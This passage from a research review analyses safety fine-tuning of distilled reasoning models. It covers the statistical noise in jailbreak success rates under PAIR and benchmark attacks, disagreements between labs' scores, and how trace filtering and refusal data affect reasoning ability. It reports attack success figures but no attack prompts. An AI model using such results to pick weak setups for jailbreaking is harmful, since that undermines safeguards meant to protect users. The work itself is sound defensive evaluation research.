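Zhang and colleagues, who ran the test of weak vacillation, measured attack success on 50 AdvBench questions, so each question counts for 2 percentage points. When two students both fail on about 10% of questions, the standard error of the gap between them is 6 points, and the gap has to reach about 12 points, or six questions, to exceed the noise. When both fail on about 50%, it has to reach 20 points.

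The standard error formula is unreliable when the observed failure rate is zero. The 7B student trained on template traces resisted all 50 PAIR attacks, which gives a standard error of zero, but a student with a true failure rate of 5% would also resist all 50 about one time in thirteen.

PAIR adds another source of noise. Its attacking model writes with high randomness and gets up to three attempts per question, so a rerun would produce different attacks.

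Averaging over four students reduces the noise. In the revised paper, the PAIR attack's average success rate was 63.0% after default traces, 26.0% after the RealSafe instruction, 13.0% after the improved instruction, 13.5% after short traces and 7.0% after template traces. The RealSafe instruction is clearly better than default traces, and the improved instruction is clearly better than the RealSafe one, by 13 points or about three standard errors. The improved instruction and short traces are indistinguishable, and template traces beat them by only about two standard errors.

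The filter that removed weak vacillation cut attack success from 45.0% to 21.0%. Neither figure is possible with exactly 50 responses, so each must average at least two sets of 50. The gap is about 3.7 standard errors if the 100 or more responses are independent, and 2.6 if repeated attacks on the same question add no information. The effect is therefore probably real, although it could easily be 10 points instead of 24.

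### Repeated training runs

A standard error for the test questions covers only part of the noise. Fine-tuning also depends on a random seed, which sets the order of the samples, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Wang and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs for their main comparisons. Zhang and colleagues sampled each AIME problem four times, which reduces the randomness of the answers, but their result still comes from 30 problems and one trained model.

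In and colleagues trained each model once, sampled its responses five times at a high temperature, and reported the mean and standard deviation for six sets of harmful prompts. For the 7B student trained on STAR-1, harmful compliance averaged 22.9% across the six sets, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. That 2.2 is the average of the six sets' standard deviations. If the sets vary independently, the standard deviation of the average compliance rate is closer to 1 point. PAIR, with 64 prompts, varied most, with a standard deviation as high as 6.7 points for one student.

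Changes to the data that should hardly matter give a rough idea of the training noise. When In and colleagues used another language model to write the one-sentence judgement of harm, the 7B student's harmful compliance went from 14.3% to 12.1% or 13.1%, and the 8B student's went from 4.8% to 9.4% or 9.6%. The wording may have caused some of this change, so seed noise could be smaller. Pham and colleagues, whose Llama 2 student does not write traces, reported intervals of less than a point either way with 1,000 safety examples.

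The 7B gap in the judge-score ablation would be only two standard deviations wide if seed noise had a standard deviation of about 3.3 points in average safety. The 8B student's jumps in the test by In and colleagues come close to that. But the 1.5B student showed a larger gap in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain both. Training each student three times on each set would take 12 runs, most of them under an hour.

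### The same model in different laboratories

Different teams' scores for the same released model often differ by more than the sampling error. The table gives safety rates in percent before any safety training. The column for In and colleagues, who measure compliance, shows the share of prompts the model did not comply with.

| R1 distillation | StrongREJECT, Jiang | StrongREJECT, Wang | StrongREJECT, In | WildJailbreak, Jiang | WildJailbreak, Wang |
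|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 19.2 | 18.2 | 34.2 | 48.8 | 53.2 |
| 7B | 36.4 | 36.1 | 26.5 | 49.6 | 50.0 |
| 8B | 46.6 | 59.1 | 22.0 | 48.8 | 53.2 |
| 14B | 42.8 | 68.4 | 21.1 | 54.8 | 60.0 |
| 32B | 50.5 | 74.1 | 18.8 | 57.2 | 58.4 |

Jiang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used Llama-Guard and greedy decoding, so their figures should match. They do for the two smallest models, but they differ by 12.5 points at 8B and by about 24 at 14B and 32B. On WildJailbreak, their figures never differ by more than about five points. The two papers cite different publications for Llama-Guard, which suggests they used different versions, but a different version should have shifted the 7B result too.

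A difference in prompt format fits the pattern somewhat better. The R1 prompt format includes a marker that opens the reasoning trace, and without it a model may skip or shorten its reasoning. When Jiang and colleagues forced the 8B model to think only briefly, its safety rate rose from 46.6% to 98.1% on StrongREJECT but only from 48.8% to 70.8% on WildJailbreak. If Wang and colleagues' format sometimes shortened the larger models' reasoning, it would mainly raise their StrongREJECT scores. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the 7B model was unaffected.

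In and colleagues find that the larger models are *less* safe on StrongREJECT, the opposite of what the other two teams report. Their judges test for compliance, and a capable model that complies fluently may fail more often. In and colleagues also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, so some of the judged responses contained a trace but no answer.

The teams' results differ more when each team does its own training. After SafeChain training, the 7B student's StrongREJECT safety rate was 53.4% for Jiang and colleagues and 64.9% for Wang and colleagues. The two teams had measured nearly the same rate before training, so the training itself is the most likely cause of the difference. Jiang and colleagues' run took about 10,000 update steps, while Wang and colleagues' usual settings would give about 1,560 on the same data. The gain from SafeChain on this benchmark was 17.0 points for Jiang and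 colleagues, 28.8 for Wang and colleagues, and 1.9 for In and colleagues.

These gaps, 12.5 points for the untrained 8B model and 11.5 for the SafeChain-trained 7B student, are about as large as the 11.9 points that Wang and colleagues attribute to judge scoring. The ablation is still useful evidence because both of its arms had the same training and tests, so most quirks of the setup affected them equally. It also used the two student sizes on which the laboratories agree. But another team repeating it with its own settings might find a benefit of 5 points or 20.

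### Reasoning scores disagree too

Measurements of reasoning ability vary just as much between studies. The table shows accuracy in percent before safety training.

| Study | MATH-500, 7B | MATH-500, 8B | AIME 2024, 7B | AIME 2024, 8B | HumanEval, 7B | HumanEval, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 83.4 | 86.6 | 40.0 | 16.7 | 39.0 | 45.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 86.2 | 81.0 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 73.8 | 76.8 |
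| In and colleagues | 84.6 | 72.4 | 43.3 | 23.3 | 77.4 | 66.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 93.0 | 63.8 | 49.2 | 39.2 | – | – |

The 8B model's MATH-500 score varies by 23 points across papers. Length limits can't fully explain this, because Zhang and colleagues got the lowest score despite allowing up to 32,768 tokens per problem, while In and colleagues allowed 6,000.

The HumanEval column shows conflicting effects of SafeChain on the 7B student. Jiang and colleagues found that its score rose from 39.0% to 63.4%, Wang and colleagues found no change at 73.8%, and In and colleagues found a drop from 77.4% to 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues' coding tests penalized the model for repeating words it had already written. Code has to repeat variable names, so the penalty probably held down the student's score before safety training. The apparent gain may be a recovery from that penalty, since a safety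 dataset is unlikely to have taught the student to program.

### What moves reasoning ability

No published comparison of filters on safety traces shows a detectable change in reasoning ability. Wang and colleagues' comparison of top and medium scores could not have detected a loss smaller than about five points. When Zhang and colleagues removed weak vacillation, they reported only the effect on attack success. Many filters also change the mix of prompts, but this had no visible effect on reasoning when In and colleagues varied the number of harmless samples from 0 to 500. The 7B student's reasoning average stayed between 68.0% and 70.7% and the 8B student's between 58.7% and 61.9%, with no trend in either.

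In and colleagues also read too much into small changes in reasoning. They conclude that removing either the opening sentence of their traces or the line that ends the deliberation degrades reasoning. Without the opening sentence, the 8B student lost 3.5 points but the 7B student gained 1.0. Without the closing line, the 7B student lost 4.8 points and the 8B student lost 0.5. The standard error of these gaps is about 3.4 points, again mostly because of AIME.

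The large losses in reasoning ability come from the source and form of the responses. The clearest examples are the collapse in LiveCodeBench scores after training on GPT-3.5's short answers and Qwen3-1.7B's loss in *ThinkSafe* after learning from an R1 model. Refusals without a real reasoning trace can hurt reasoning just as much. The table gives average reasoning accuracy in percent before and after training on such refusals. In and colleagues used stock refusals, and Zhang and colleagues used an empty trace with a one-line refusal.

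| Student | Stock refusals, before | Stock refusals, after | Empty traces, before | Empty traces, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation 7B | 72.6 | 55.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| R1 distillation 8B | 58.1 | 54.1 | 47.2 | 44.3 |
| R1 distillation 14B | 74.4 | 71.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 80.0 | 66.8 |
| R1 distillation 32B | 76.0 | 75.7 | 73.5 | 54.4 |

The empty-trace figures come from the revised paper, where training without traces cut Qwen3-14B's LiveCodeBench score from 63.9% to 25.9% and the 32B student's MATH-500 score from 92.2% to 52.2%. Both drops are more than seven standard errors. The 32B student scored between 73.0% and 75.6% on average after training on any of the five kinds of data that kept a trace. In the paper's first version, which used a partly different set of students, training without traces did little harm on average.

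The damage to reasoning is large but inconsistent. Stock refusals badly hurt the 7B student but not the 32B student, while empty traces badly hurt the 32B student but not the 7B student. The two datasets differ, as do the benchmarks behind the averages, but seed noise may also contribute to the inconsistency. Perhaps a student that has learned to end its trace early sometimes does the same on mathematics and programming, depending on small differences in training.

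The learning rate also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that rates well above 5 × 10⁻⁶ markedly reduced the 7B student's reasoning ability and made the model less safe. A builder who wants to protect reasoning ability should therefore keep full traces and use a low learning rate before spending money on a stricter judge.

### Filters in general reasoning data

Builders of general reasoning datasets also have to choose filters, and they are trying to improve the same skills that safety researchers want to preserve. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of how to construct such datasets, treats question filtering, deduplication, the choice of teacher and answer filtering as separate steps, with filtering strategies for mathematics, code and science. No equivalent study exists for safety traces, where each team has tested one or two steps of its own recipe and left the others fixed.

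The other evidence from general data favours careful selection, but few of the comparisons include a proper control. Wang and colleagues cite LIMR, where 1,400 selected samples outperformed the full set of 8,500 in reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that they would beat a random 1,400. The study of diverse mathematical traces did include random selection, and varied solutions did modestly better than random ones.

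Such results apply only partly to safety filtering. A filter on mathematical answers can remove real errors by comparing the answers with a known solution, but a judge of safety traces has only written criteria, and two careful people could disagree about whether a trace that helps a novelist is flawed. The effects of filtering are also easier to see in general data, because the training is long and directly targets the benchmark. STAR-1's 40 update steps are too few to teach much mathematics, and may also be too few to destroy the model's existing ability.

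The results should apply best to the harmless samples in a safety dataset, which look like general reasoning data and have traces several times longer than those for harmful prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' training sets, the 100 harmless samples averaged 1,428 in length, compared with 397 for refusals written under the improved instruction. If checking answers for correctness helps in general data, a builder could also check the answers to harmless mathematics or programming samples in a safety set. No study of supervised safety data has compared checked with unchecked harmless samples.
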